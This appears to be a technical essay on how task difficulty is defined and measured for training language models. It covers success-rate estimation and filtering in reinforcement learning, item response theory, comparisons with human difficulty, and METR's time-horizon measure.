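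The loop starts with theorems whose proofs are available, such as elementary-school mathematics. The prover trains until it succeeds on nearly all of them with probability at least p. The proposer, which Chen and Li call a conjecturer, then moves from each theorem to a random neighbour. They set ε to p/2, so the prover still succeeds on the neighbour with probability at least p/2. If p is 0.5, this is at least one attempt in four, so ten attempts produce a valid proof at least 94% of the time. The prover then trains on the neighbours and their proofs, which brings its success rate back up to p. Without this retraining, the guaranteed success rate would fall to zero after two steps.

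Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the prover can prove then grows exponentially with the number of rounds, provided that the graph is infinite and has no bottlenecks. In the simplest case, this means that for any finite set of theorems, at least a fixed share of their connections, 1/κ, must lead out of the set. If the prover falls short on a share e of its training theorems, the guaranteed number grows each round by a factor of

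((1 − e) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²

If half the connections lead out (κ = 2) and e is 5%, the guaranteed growth is about 18% a round. Growth is no longer guaranteed once e reaches 12.5%.

The theorem also assumes that the loop can obtain a list of any theorem's neighbours. This is possible in Chen and Li's example, the discrete logarithm problem, where the solver has to find an exponent. A small instance is to find which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. The answer is 2⁷, or 128. Doubling 13 gives 26, which leaves a remainder of 3, so the answer for 3 must be the next power, 2⁸. Anyone can therefore turn the problem for 13 into the problem for 3 without solving either. A prover that knows this trick and can solve one can also solve the other.

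This example is encouraging because it produces new problems of similar difficulty without measuring difficulty. But the problems form a closed loop, each with one neighbour on either side. However long a run of them is, it has at most two neighbours outside it, so the growth theorem doesn't apply. For theorems in general, Chen and Li assume access to neighbours and offer no method of finding them. Applying their definition directly would mean running every prover in the class on both theorems, which is more work than measuring one model's success rate. The class also has to exclude provers that have merely memorised a proof, because a prover that could do nothing but recite the proof of one theorem would separate that theorem from all its neighbours. Search cost has a similar problem with a single division, where a program that just prints "2" makes the measure useless.

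Even with a list of neighbours, a random walk may not lead anywhere interesting. Neighbours are about equally hard for every prover in the class, and the prover could keep accumulating variations on the same arithmetic problem. Chen and Li therefore propose a measure of diversity, which counts the theorems within a few steps of anything the prover can prove. If two provers can each prove six theorems, but one prover's theorems are all in a single cluster and the other's are spread over two, the second prover has more theorems within reach.

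Their improved conjecturer favours neighbours that give access to more of the graph. Suppose each cluster contains 1,000 theorems, all neighbours of one another, and each theorem also has one neighbour in each of five other clusters. A random walk leaves its cluster on about one step in 200, while a walk guided by the improved conjecturer leaves on about five steps in six. This calculation applies to very regular clusters, and nobody knows whether real mathematics has this structure. Chen and Li also note that their conjecturer adapts to the class of provers but not to the current prover, and that it can't combine two theorems, such as "X implies Y" and "Y implies Z", into a third.

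### Does difficulty have to depend on the solver?

The candidates fail in different places:

| Definition | Refers to solver and budget | Survives rewording | Computable before solving | Shows the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement size | No | No | Yes | No |
| Search cost | Budget only | Mostly | No | No |
| Shortest proof | No | If a short proof links the wordings | No | No |
| Shortest hint | Yes | Depends on the solver | No | Yes |
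| Neighbouring theorems | A class of provers | Depends on the class | Only if someone supplies the neighbours | Partly |

The two definitions that help to find the next step both depend on who is solving the problem. Dean and Naibo defend a notion of difficulty that doesn't depend on the solver, arguing that settling open questions is inherently difficult for any computer, for essentially the same reason that it is difficult for people. But their argument concerns an infinite class of statements, and a training loop has to choose between individual ones. For any single theorem with a proof, some program contains that proof and can print it immediately. Some comparisons hold for almost any realistic solver (for example, factoring is harder than multiplying), but they are too coarse to set a curriculum.

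For individual tasks, then, dependence on the solver is part of what difficulty means. If we used a measure that ignored the gap between forward and reverse addition, for example, we would choose the wrong sums for a transformer. This dependence also weakens the requirement that rewording a task should leave its difficulty unchanged, because a new wording that changes the solver's chances has made the task easier or harder for that solver. In practice, though, a measurement goes out of date as the model trains, and it may be wrong for another model.

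Levin's formula can be adapted to a particular model by replacing the program length with log₂(1/p), where p is the model's success rate on the task. The model needs about 1/p attempts to solve the task, so if each attempt takes t steps, the search takes about t/p steps, the logarithm of which is log₂(1/p) + log₂ t. For a model that succeeds once in eight attempts of 1,024 steps each, this is 3 + 10 = 13. A developer can estimate p by letting the model attempt the task.

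## How well does a model's success rate measure difficulty?

Developers estimate p, a model's chance of solving a task in a single attempt, by running k attempts under fixed sampling settings and calculating p̂ = c/k, where c is the number of correct attempts. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) estimates success rate this way and adds that difficulty also depends on what counts as success.

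Success rate is the standard proxy for difficulty in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, partly because training already includes several attempts at each task, which are enough for a rough estimate. Success rate also determines how strong a training signal those attempts provide.

### Why the signal is strongest at p = 1/2

Reinforcement learning compares each attempt's reward with the average reward, which is p̂. Each correct attempt therefore scores 1 − p̂ above the average, and each wrong one scores p̂ below it. With two successes in eight attempts, p̂ is 0.25, so the correct attempts score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.

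The average squared difference shows how strong the signal is. A share p̂ of the attempts is correct and a share 1 − p̂ is wrong, so it equals

p̂(1 − p̂)² + (1 − p̂)p̂² = p̂(1 − p̂)

This is the variance of the rewards within the group, which is zero when all the attempts get the same reward. The true variance of a single reward r has the same form. Since r is either 0 or 1, r² = r, so the variance is E[r²] − E[r]² = p − p² = p(1 − p). It is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and largest at p = 1/2, where it is 0.25. At p = 0.05 it is 0.0475, about a fifth of the maximum.

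GRPO, a widely used training method, also divides each difference by the group's standard deviation. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) shows that every group with mixed results then carries the same total signal, so difficulty affects only how often a group is mixed. For k attempts at success rate p, the probability of a mixed group is 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k. With eight attempts, this is 99.2% at p = 0.5 and 33.7% at p = 0.05. The best success rate is still 1/2, but moderately hard tasks lose less signal than they would without the division. At p = 0.2, the variance is 64% of its maximum, while the chance of a mixed group is 84% of its maximum.

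A strong signal doesn't mean the model has a lot to learn from a task. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) argue that the distance between the current model and the ideal one for a task is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the model's success rate and β is the strength of a penalty for changing the model. This is a good approximation when β is large, but it isn't a true lower limit, because their exact formula always gives a smaller distance at p = 1/2. When β is small, the distance is greatest for tasks the model usually fails.

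### Filtering a pool of problems

Bae and colleagues tested filters that keep only problems of medium difficulty. A 3-billion-parameter model attempted each problem 16 times, and the filter discarded the problem if p̂ fell outside a chosen range. This continued until 16 problems remained for that training step. Because the model makes new attempts at every step, the filter adjusts as the model improves.

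| Problems kept | Average score on five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
| p̂ above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 |
| p̂ between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1 |
| p̂ between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9 |
| Only the hard or only the easy end removed | 23.8 to 25.9 |

The 0.3–0.7 filter also raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 39.6 to 41.8. With the narrowest range, the smaller model beat the best result of unfiltered training in less than half as many steps, but filling each batch took many more attempts.

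Chance may account for part of these differences. Removing only the problems that the model never solved lowered the score to 24.9, even though such problems give no signal about correctness. One more correct answer on AIME, one of the five benchmarks, raises the AIME score by about 3.3 points and the average by about 0.7.

Filtering matters more when a model can already solve most of the problems. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collected about 78,000 open-source mathematics problems and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, attempt each one eight times. The model solved more than 80% of the problems on all eight attempts, 12.2% on some and 6.3% on none. Its average score on eight benchmarks was 61.2 before training. Training on the whole collection raised that average by 1.1 points, while training on the best filtered subset raised it by 5.8.

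### What eight attempts can show

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate p on a task. The standard error of p̂ is √(p(1 − p)/k), or about 0.18 for p = 0.5 and k = 8. A filter that keeps tasks with p̂ between 0.3 and 0.7 keeps those that the model solves three, four or five times out of eight. It has a 29% chance of rejecting a task with p = 0.5, the ideal value, and a 20% chance of accepting one with p = 0.2.

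The uncertainty does most harm when every attempt fails:

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 8 attempts | Chance of no success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 17% | Under 0.1% |

If a model solves a task once in 20 attempts on average, it will still fail eight times in a row about two times in three, making the task look impossible. Even with a success rate of 0.31, it fails eight times in a row about 5% of the time. Eight failures are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with any success rate from zero to about 0.31. That range covers broken tasks, tasks far beyond the model and tasks that would suit it now. Curriculum designers most need to tell these apart, because they include the tasks the model should learn next.

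Researchers nonetheless label problems as hard when a model fails every attempt. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) does so if none of eight attempts succeeds. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, checked 218 problems that an earlier procedure had excluded because they earned no reward during training. Given 128 more attempts at each, the model solved 116 of them at least once. Some of the other 102 may be solvable too, since a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 28% chance of failing all 128.

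Other problems with no successes are only slightly too hard for the model. Lu and colleagues took 98 problems with known solutions that gpt-oss-120b had failed eight times, and showed the model a worked solution to one simpler, related problem. It then solved 78 of the 98 at least once.

### Lucky estimates

Choosing tasks by a noisy estimate also favours tasks whose success rates were overestimated by chance. Suppose a pool contains 900 tasks with p = 0.05 and 100 with p = 0.5, and a developer keeps those that the model solves at least twice in eight attempts. About 96 of the tasks with p = 0.5 pass, but so do about 52 of those with p = 0.05. More than a third of the selected tasks therefore have a measured success rate of at least 0.25 but a true rate of only 0.05. If the model attempts each of these 52 tasks eight more times, it will probably fail all eight attempts on about 34 of them.

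When a self-improvement loop keeps the best-scoring of several candidates, the winner's measured lead over the average tends to overstate its true lead. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), the true lead is, on average, the measured lead multiplied by the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. If half the variation is noise, the lead shrinks by half, on average, when the candidates are measured again.

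Luck matters less when the same attempts are used for both filtering and training, as in Bae and colleagues' method, because a group with both successes and failures provides a training signal even if the mix arose by chance. Luck is a bigger problem when earlier results are used to choose which tasks the model will practise later, or when the estimated success rate p̂ sets a proposer's reward in self-play.

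### The success rate keeps changing

Even a perfect estimate of the success rate p applies only to one model under one set of conditions. Temperature, for example, controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature zero, the model gives essentially the same answer every time, so p is close to 0 or 1. At a higher temperature, p for the same task might be 0.3.

If one success is enough, the measured success rate depends on the number of attempts. When each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.05, this is 34% with eight attempts and 96% with 64. The success rate also depends on how attempts are combined. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a small general-purpose model answered 52.5% of mathematics questions correctly with a single answer at zero temperature, and 58.3% when the most common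 of five sampled answers was used.

A limit on answer length can make a problem look much harder than it is. Lu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on problems that GPT-5-nano had failed at least once. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b failed all eight attempts on 33.1% of them, but with 64,000 tokens this fell to 10.6%. But when Chakma and colleagues raised the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens for a much smaller model, the set of hard problems changed no more than when they repeated the measurement with the same limit.

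One model's results also don't fully predict another's. Between GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-120b, 32.3% of the problems changed category (never, sometimes or always solved), although some would also have changed if Lu and colleagues had tested the same model twice.

Training changes p with every update. Chakma and colleagues followed 156 problems that earlier researchers had labelled unlearnable, and the average success rate on them rose by 12 to 13 percentage points after 120 training steps. Bae and colleagues' results suggest that old measurements can cancel out the benefit of filtering. When they measured success rates once, before training, and kept only problems between 0.2 and 0.8, the final score was 26.3, the same as with no filter. When they measured again at every step, it was 29.8. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) warns that on a large dataset an estimate of p may be out of date by the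 time the model returns to the problem.

### Getting better estimates

More attempts reduce the noise, but halving the standard error takes four times as many. Chakma and colleagues worked out how many attempts a reliable label needs. They defined a problem as hard if p̂ was at most 0.1, then compared the lists of hard problems that two separate measurements of the same model would produce. They measured agreement as the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

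| Attempts per problem | Agreement between the two lists |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| About 40 | 0.80 |
| 242 (projected) | 0.90 |

These figures are for one small model and 1,023 problems, many of them close to the cut-off. Making 242 attempts at each problem in a collection of 78,000 would take about 19 million attempts, and the results would start to go out of date the next time the model was updated. A developer could save effort by retesting only the problems the model never solved, but ruling out a success rate above 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 299 failures in a row on each problem. For the 6.3% of Lu and colleagues' problems that were never solved, this would take about 1.5 million attempts, more than twice as many as the original measurement of the whole collection used.

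Noisy labels may do less harm to training than these figures suggest. Chakma and colleagues compared two ways of excluding supposedly unlearnable problems. One removed 5.0% of the usable training signal and the other removed 27.6%, yet the resulting models differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. The experiment was too small to show that they were equally good. Labelling errors can average out over the many tasks in a training run, but they remain a problem for any claim that one particular task is beyond the model.

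Another way to get more data is to pool results across training steps. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025), by Qu, Wang and colleagues, describes a method called MoPPS, which keeps a running estimate for each problem as a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. The simplest such estimate starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, then adds each real result to the count. MoPPS uses its estimates to choose problems without making extra attempts. It performed about as well as dynamic sampling, which attempts more problems than it needs and drops those where the attempts all succeed or all fail, while using 21% as many attempts.

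Pooling old and new results makes the estimate less noisy but slower to reflect improvement. If a model fails a problem eight times and later solves it in three of eight attempts, the pooled estimate is (3 + 1)/(16 + 2), or 0.22, even though the latest results suggest 0.375. The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so eight failures give an estimate of 0.1 instead of zero. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) uses this kind of smoothing so that groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail still provide a signal. However, after eight failures, an impossible task gets the same 0.1 as one slightly too hard for the model.

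At the start of training, there are no earlier results to pool. When Sha and colleagues compared selection methods over the first ten steps, 42.5% of the groups that MoPPS chose had uniform results, compared with 37.9% for random choice. Their method, ThinkPrior, bases its initial estimates on a smaller model's 16 attempts at each problem, then updates them with the larger model's results. Over 16 runs, this cut the share of uniform groups in the first ten steps by 55% compared with starting from no information, but made no clear difference to final accuracy. Adding ThinkPrior to dynamic sampling reduced the number of attempts by about 875 per run, or 10.6%, at the same accuracy. The initial estimates took 4,000 attempts by the smaller model, but later runs can reuse those estimates.

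A third approach predicts p from results on related tasks. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model on the results of all the problems so far to estimate the success rate even of a problem that the main model has never attempted. With this predictor, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 67.4 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.0 for dynamic sampling and 65.5 for random choice. Across the paper's experiments, the predictor used up to 69% fewer attempts than dynamic sampling. *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) links problems that appear similar in meaning and reasoning, and lets each group share an estimate.

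Prediction works only to the extent that similar problems are similarly hard. Multiplication and factoring problems, for example, can look alike but differ greatly in difficulty. The 2026 predictor became less accurate on tasks unlike those in its training data. Lugoloobi and colleagues instead predict success from the model's internal activations before it writes an answer.

### What an exact success rate would still leave out

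With unlimited attempts, a developer could know p exactly and still not know why the model fails. Each of these tasks could have a success rate of 0.2:

- **Hard:** the task needs an idea that the model finds in one attempt out of five.
- **Tedious:** the task has 160 routine steps, and the model gets each one right 99% of the time (0.99¹⁶⁰ is about 0.2).
- **Ambiguous:** the task has several possible readings, and the model chooses the one its writer intended one time in five.
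- **Wrongly keyed:** the answer key contains a mistake that the model also makes one time in five.

All four tasks have a reward variance of 0.16, so a filter based on success rate keeps or discards them together. Training on the first may teach the model a new idea, and the second may make it more careful. The third teaches it to guess what one writer meant, and the fourth rewards it for giving wrong answers.

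Filtering by p̂ removes the less harmful tasks with wrong answer keys and keeps the more harmful ones. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes "inactive" wrong labels, which the model never produces, from "active" ones, which it sometimes produces. If the label is inactive, every attempt earns zero and the task only wastes effort. If it is active, some attempts earn a reward and others don't, so the task passes the filter and training reinforces the error.

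Filtering can also raise the proportion of tasks with wrong answer keys. A capable model seldom gives the same wrong answer as the key in every attempt, so few of these tasks are among the problems it always solves. Suppose 3% of the answers in Lu and colleagues' collection were wrong, and none belonged to problems the model always solved. Problems with wrong answers would then make up about 16% of the rest, from which filtering selects useful tasks.

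Studies disagree about how much wrong answers in the training data harm a model. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurably worse performance when 20–30% of the answers were wrong, and found no safe level of error. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, and in most settings found little effect when up to 30% were replaced. The limit varied widely. Qwen models tolerated 70% wrong answers on one mathematics dataset but got worse with 50% on graph problems.

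Some systems avoid the most doubtful tasks by rejecting every task the model never solves. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which describes a self-play system for tool use, gives no difficulty reward for such tasks because they are probably ill-posed, ambiguous or unsolvable. This is reasonable for tasks a model has just invented, but it also discards sound tasks that are slightly too hard.

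If seven of eight attempts at a problem give the same answer and the answer key has a different one, the key may be wrong, or the model may be making the same mistake each time. To tell which, a developer needs evidence from outside the model, such as whether people who tried the problem solved it.

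## Do people and models find the same tasks hard?

How hard a task is for people is a better guide to how hard it is for models when the tasks compared vary widely in difficulty. Software tasks that take people hours are usually harder for models than tasks that take seconds, but human measures of difficulty often put tasks of a similar level in the wrong order for models. People's results can also help to separate hard problems from broken ones. If people have solved a problem, it has an answer, and a model that always fails it still has something to learn.

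### Measures of difficulty for people

Researchers take these measures from people's judgements, people's results or the text of the task.

| Evidence | Measures | What else affects them |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | School grade, expert rating | When schools teach the topic, what the expert happens to know |
| Results | Competition rating, time a skilled person needs | Who took part, how much routine work the task involves |
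| Text | Question length, answer length, number of reasoning steps | Writing style, how finely the solution's writer divided it |

Experts can rate difficulty more specifically than easy, medium or hard. For example, they can use Bloom's taxonomy to grade the kind of thinking a question requires, from remembering to evaluating. A competition problem's rating depends on who solved it, so the rating is high if only strong contestants did.

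The number of reasoning steps seems to be the closest thing word problems have to a digit count, though it can vary with the writer, since one may fit into a single line what another spreads over four.

### Item response theory

To compare these measures with difficulty for models, researchers need a rating based on models' results. The simplest is the share of models that solve a task. Item response theory (IRT), which test designers developed for exams, estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each test-taker together, from a table of right and wrong answers. Its simplest version, the Rasch or one-parameter version, uses this formula:

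P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if its ability is one point higher than the difficulty and 12% if it is two points lower. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table. Only the differences between them matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

IRT is most useful when test-takers have attempted different tasks. Suppose only strong models, with an ability of 2, attempted task A, and only weak ones, with an ability of −1, attempted task B. Half of each group succeeded. The two tasks have the same average score, but IRT gives A a difficulty of 2 and B a difficulty of −1. A model with an ability of 1 would have a 27% chance of solving A and an 88% chance of solving B. This works only if other tasks link the two groups, since otherwise the table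 doesn't show which group is stronger.

If every model attempts every task, the Rasch formula ranks the tasks in the same order as their average scores, but it also provides a scale that a curriculum could use. Bae and colleagues got their best results from problems with a success rate between 0.3 and 0.7, which corresponds to a difficulty within about 0.85 of the model's ability on the IRT scale. A developer could estimate the model's ability from a sample of tasks, select the rest by their difficulty ratings, and choose harder tasks as the model improves.

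However, the formula assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for all solvers, so if A is harder than B for one model, it must be harder for every model. This assumption fails if one model is better at geometry and another is better at algebra.

More complex versions of IRT relax the assumptions by adding parameters for how sharply a task separates strong solvers from weak ones, how often a guess succeeds, and how often even the best solver fails. The extra parameters don't always help. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tried a four-parameter version, which placed questions that no model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale. A low maximum success rate explains those failures as well as high difficulty does.

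Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, tested how well a single difficulty number per question predicts results. They gave 2,000 mathematics questions to 35 models, hid 20% of the results and predicted them with different versions of IRT. They scored each version by the chance that it gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. The one-parameter version scored 91.3%, the three-parameter version 91.0% and the two-parameter version 86.6%, although the two-parameter version did about as well as the one-parameter version under different statistical settings. One number per question therefore predicted the hidden results well. But some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because the models' overall scores ranged from 13% to 95%, so knowing which model gave an answer was already a strong clue.

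### Ratings from thousands of models

Kordi and colleagues compared human and model difficulty directly, as part of a study of training on easy and hard data. They took their results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores, which gave them between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each of six datasets:

- ARC, school science questions
- GSM8K, primary-school mathematics word problems
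- MATH, competition mathematics
- MMLU-Pro, exam questions in many subjects
- BBH, a mixed set of reasoning tasks
- MuSR, questions about long stories such as murder mysteries

They fitted the Rasch formula to each dataset separately and sorted its questions into ten equal groups by difficulty. To check the ratings, they tested two Qwen3 models that they had not used in the fit. Both did worse as the rated difficulty rose.

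The ratings also barely changed when Kordi and colleagues used a random quarter of the models. This shows that they had enough models, but not that different kinds of model agree, because each random quarter contains the same mix. Many of the thousands of models on the leaderboard are also modified versions of a few originals, so their results are far from independent.

Wrong answer keys explain little of the measured difficulty. In the hardest tenth of GSM8K, Kordi and colleagues found five mislabelled questions, less than 4% of the group.

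They then compared the ratings with human and text-based measures using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the questions in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The last column below shows the approximate chance that both measures put a random pair of questions in the same order. It is calculated from the correlation, assuming normally distributed scores without ties, and would be 50% if the orders were unrelated.

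| Dataset | Measure | Correlation with IRT difficulty | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer length | 0.56 | 70% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 0.49 | 67% |
| BBH | Question length | 0.42 | 64% |
| MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 | 47% |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer length | −0.28 | 41% |

Most of the other correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3, and school level and expert ratings were of little use. The 0.56 figure is less certain than the others because, according to a caption in the same paper, the correlations with answer length are consistently negative.

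Even the best of these measures would put about three in ten pairs of problems in the wrong order, and none is reliable across datasets. Counting steps helps predict difficulty in GSM8K, where most problems are chains of simple arithmetic and each step is another chance for error. It helps less in competition mathematics, where the hard part is more often finding the right idea, which may take only one line to write down.

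The MATH result may also arise because the leaderboard uses only Level 5 problems, the hardest of the dataset's five levels. Step counts might well separate Level 1 from Level 5 even if they can't rank the problems within Level 5.

One college-level question in MMLU-Pro suggests why school level works so poorly. It asks for the category of an enzyme that moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another. A model trained on biology textbooks can easily recall the answer, transferase, and the question was in the easiest tenth. School level reflects when people learn something, but a model has typically seen the material for every grade.

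A high-school question in the hardest tenth asks how many people a pollster must survey for a margin of error of 2.5% at 95% confidence. The standard formula gives 1,536.64, so the pollster needs 1,537 people. But 1,536 is also one of the ten options, and a solver that drops the decimals will choose it.

### Judgements and results can disagree

Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a task hard for models differs from what people consider hard. Their evidence supports this, but they did not measure the share of people who solved each question, and what people consider hard may differ from what they get wrong.

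*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses people's results for three of its six datasets. For problems from American mathematics competitions, Ding and colleagues started with the percentage of students who solved each one. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the students who sit the AIME have already done well in an easier competition. A problem that 30% of them solve is harder than one that 30% of entrants to the easier competition solve. Ding and colleagues therefore used IRT to estimate the difficulties.

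The difficulty ratings for programming problems from Codeforces and chess puzzles from Lichess come from Glicko-2, a rating system that treats each attempt as a match between the person and the problem. Glicko-2 builds on Elo, an older chess rating system that uses the same curve as the Rasch formula in different units. Under Elo, a player rated 200 points above a puzzle has about a 76% chance of solving it. Glicko-2 also allows for changes in a person's ability over time.

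The other three datasets, which include GSM8K and ARC, have ratings based on models' results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. According to Kordi and colleagues, Ding and colleagues searched for a subset of models whose difficulty rankings best matched the judgements of human annotators. Any agreement between those ratings and human judgement is therefore partly a result of how the models were chosen. Kordi and colleagues, by contrast, used every model they could find. The mathematics competitions offer a fairer comparison, because students and models can attempt the same problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to show that a model's internal activations encode how hard problems are for the model differently from how hard they are for students.

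Li and colleagues describe their difficulty ratings as specific to models and don't claim to measure human difficulty. They trained a second program to judge which of two questions had the higher rating, then used its judgements to reward a model for rewriting questions to be harder, with a separate reward for correct rewrites. Models' accuracy was on average 21.7% lower on rewritten AMC and AIME problems than on the originals.

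Some rewrites changed only the wording or the numbers, or added irrelevant information. Li and colleagues assumed that these were no harder for people, but models still did worse:

| Original difficulty for models | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80.0% | 68.6% |
| Medium | 68.6% | 55.7% |
| Hard | 62.5% | 43.8% |

If the assumption is right, models and people respond differently to the same mathematics in a new form. But Li and colleagues didn't test the rewrites on people, who can also struggle with irrelevant details and awkward numbers. Flawed rewrites may be another cause. GPT-5 judged only 42.5% of the trained model's unfiltered rewrites to be correct, although the researchers did filter and hand-check the AMC and AIME sets.

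### Many moves or much search?

A 2025 dispute over puzzles shows how solution length can be a misleading measure of difficulty even when a task's rules are exact. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, researchers at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. They took this as evidence of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

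One of the puzzles was Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs take 31 and ten take 1,023. But a short rule produces the whole solution: the solver alternates between moving the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it.

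Another was a river-crossing puzzle with restrictions on who may be together. Three pairs of people can cross in a two-person boat in 11 trips, but the solver has to find the right sequence by search. At most points there are several possible moves, many of which lead nowhere, and the solution requires bringing two people back halfway through, which looks like a mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, was nearly perfect on the 31-move Hanoi puzzle but failed the 11-move river crossing.

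The Hanoi puzzle takes almost three times as many moves as the river crossing, so by that measure it should have been harder. The models may have done worse on the river crossing because it requires more search. The Apple researchers suggested another explanation, that the models had probably seen few river-crossing puzzles of that size in training.

Critics argued that the test itself caused part of the collapse. In a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen pointed out that the longest Hanoi solutions didn't fit within the models' output limits. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, but models could write a short program that prints them all. The test also marked models as failing some larger river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, since six or more pairs can't cross in a three-person boat under those rules.

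Long solutions are still hard, despite these objections. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete a ten-disc Hanoi puzzle without an error about 36% of the time. The number of moves is therefore a reasonable way to compare the difficulty of two Hanoi puzzles, but not of a Hanoi puzzle and a river crossing. A curriculum that ordered both kinds of puzzle by length would put a short river crossing that the model can't solve ahead of a longer Hanoi puzzle that it nearly always solves.

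### How long people take

Human completion time is a better measure of task difficulty than most, at least for software. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses it to track AI progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

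For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the task counts as two hours long. Failed attempts don't enter the average, so a task that many people fail can have the same length as one that everybody finishes.

METR then fits a curve for each model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

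Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are fitted constants. This is close to IRT, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The horizon is the human time at which p = 1/2, where log₂ t = α/β. Each doubling of human time reduces the left-hand side by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether difficulty for models rises evenly with the time people take on a task. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks, without assuming that it rose in a straight line with human time. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but the curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task was on average little harder for models than a 3-minute one. Moving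 from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Human time is a weaker guide to individual tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt and had mixed results on the rest. If human time determined the chance of success, GPT-5 would have had roughly a 50% chance on each of these tasks, and METR's usual six attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time.

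Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole set. When a model attempted a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. The standard fit, based on human time and the model's overall ability, predicts about 60%.

This is a serious problem for a curriculum, because reinforcement learning needs tasks that produce a mixture of successes and failures. Tasks at GPT-5's horizon had an average success rate near the ideal 0.5, but only about a third of them would have produced that mixture. IRT ratings can mislead in the same way if each model answered each question only once. A predicted 50% chance of success may mean that every model of that ability solves the question half the time, or that half of those models always solve it and the rest never do.

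Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies that found only a weak relationship between how long tasks take people and how well models do on them, both in video understanding and across a broad range of economically useful tasks. Actual human results are therefore not always a better guide than judgements of difficulty. Human time may work better for METR's software tasks partly because they take people anywhere from seconds to about 30 hours, which makes them much easier to put in rough order than similar exam questions.

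As models improve, human times are also becoming harder to measure. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks in its set that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

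Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

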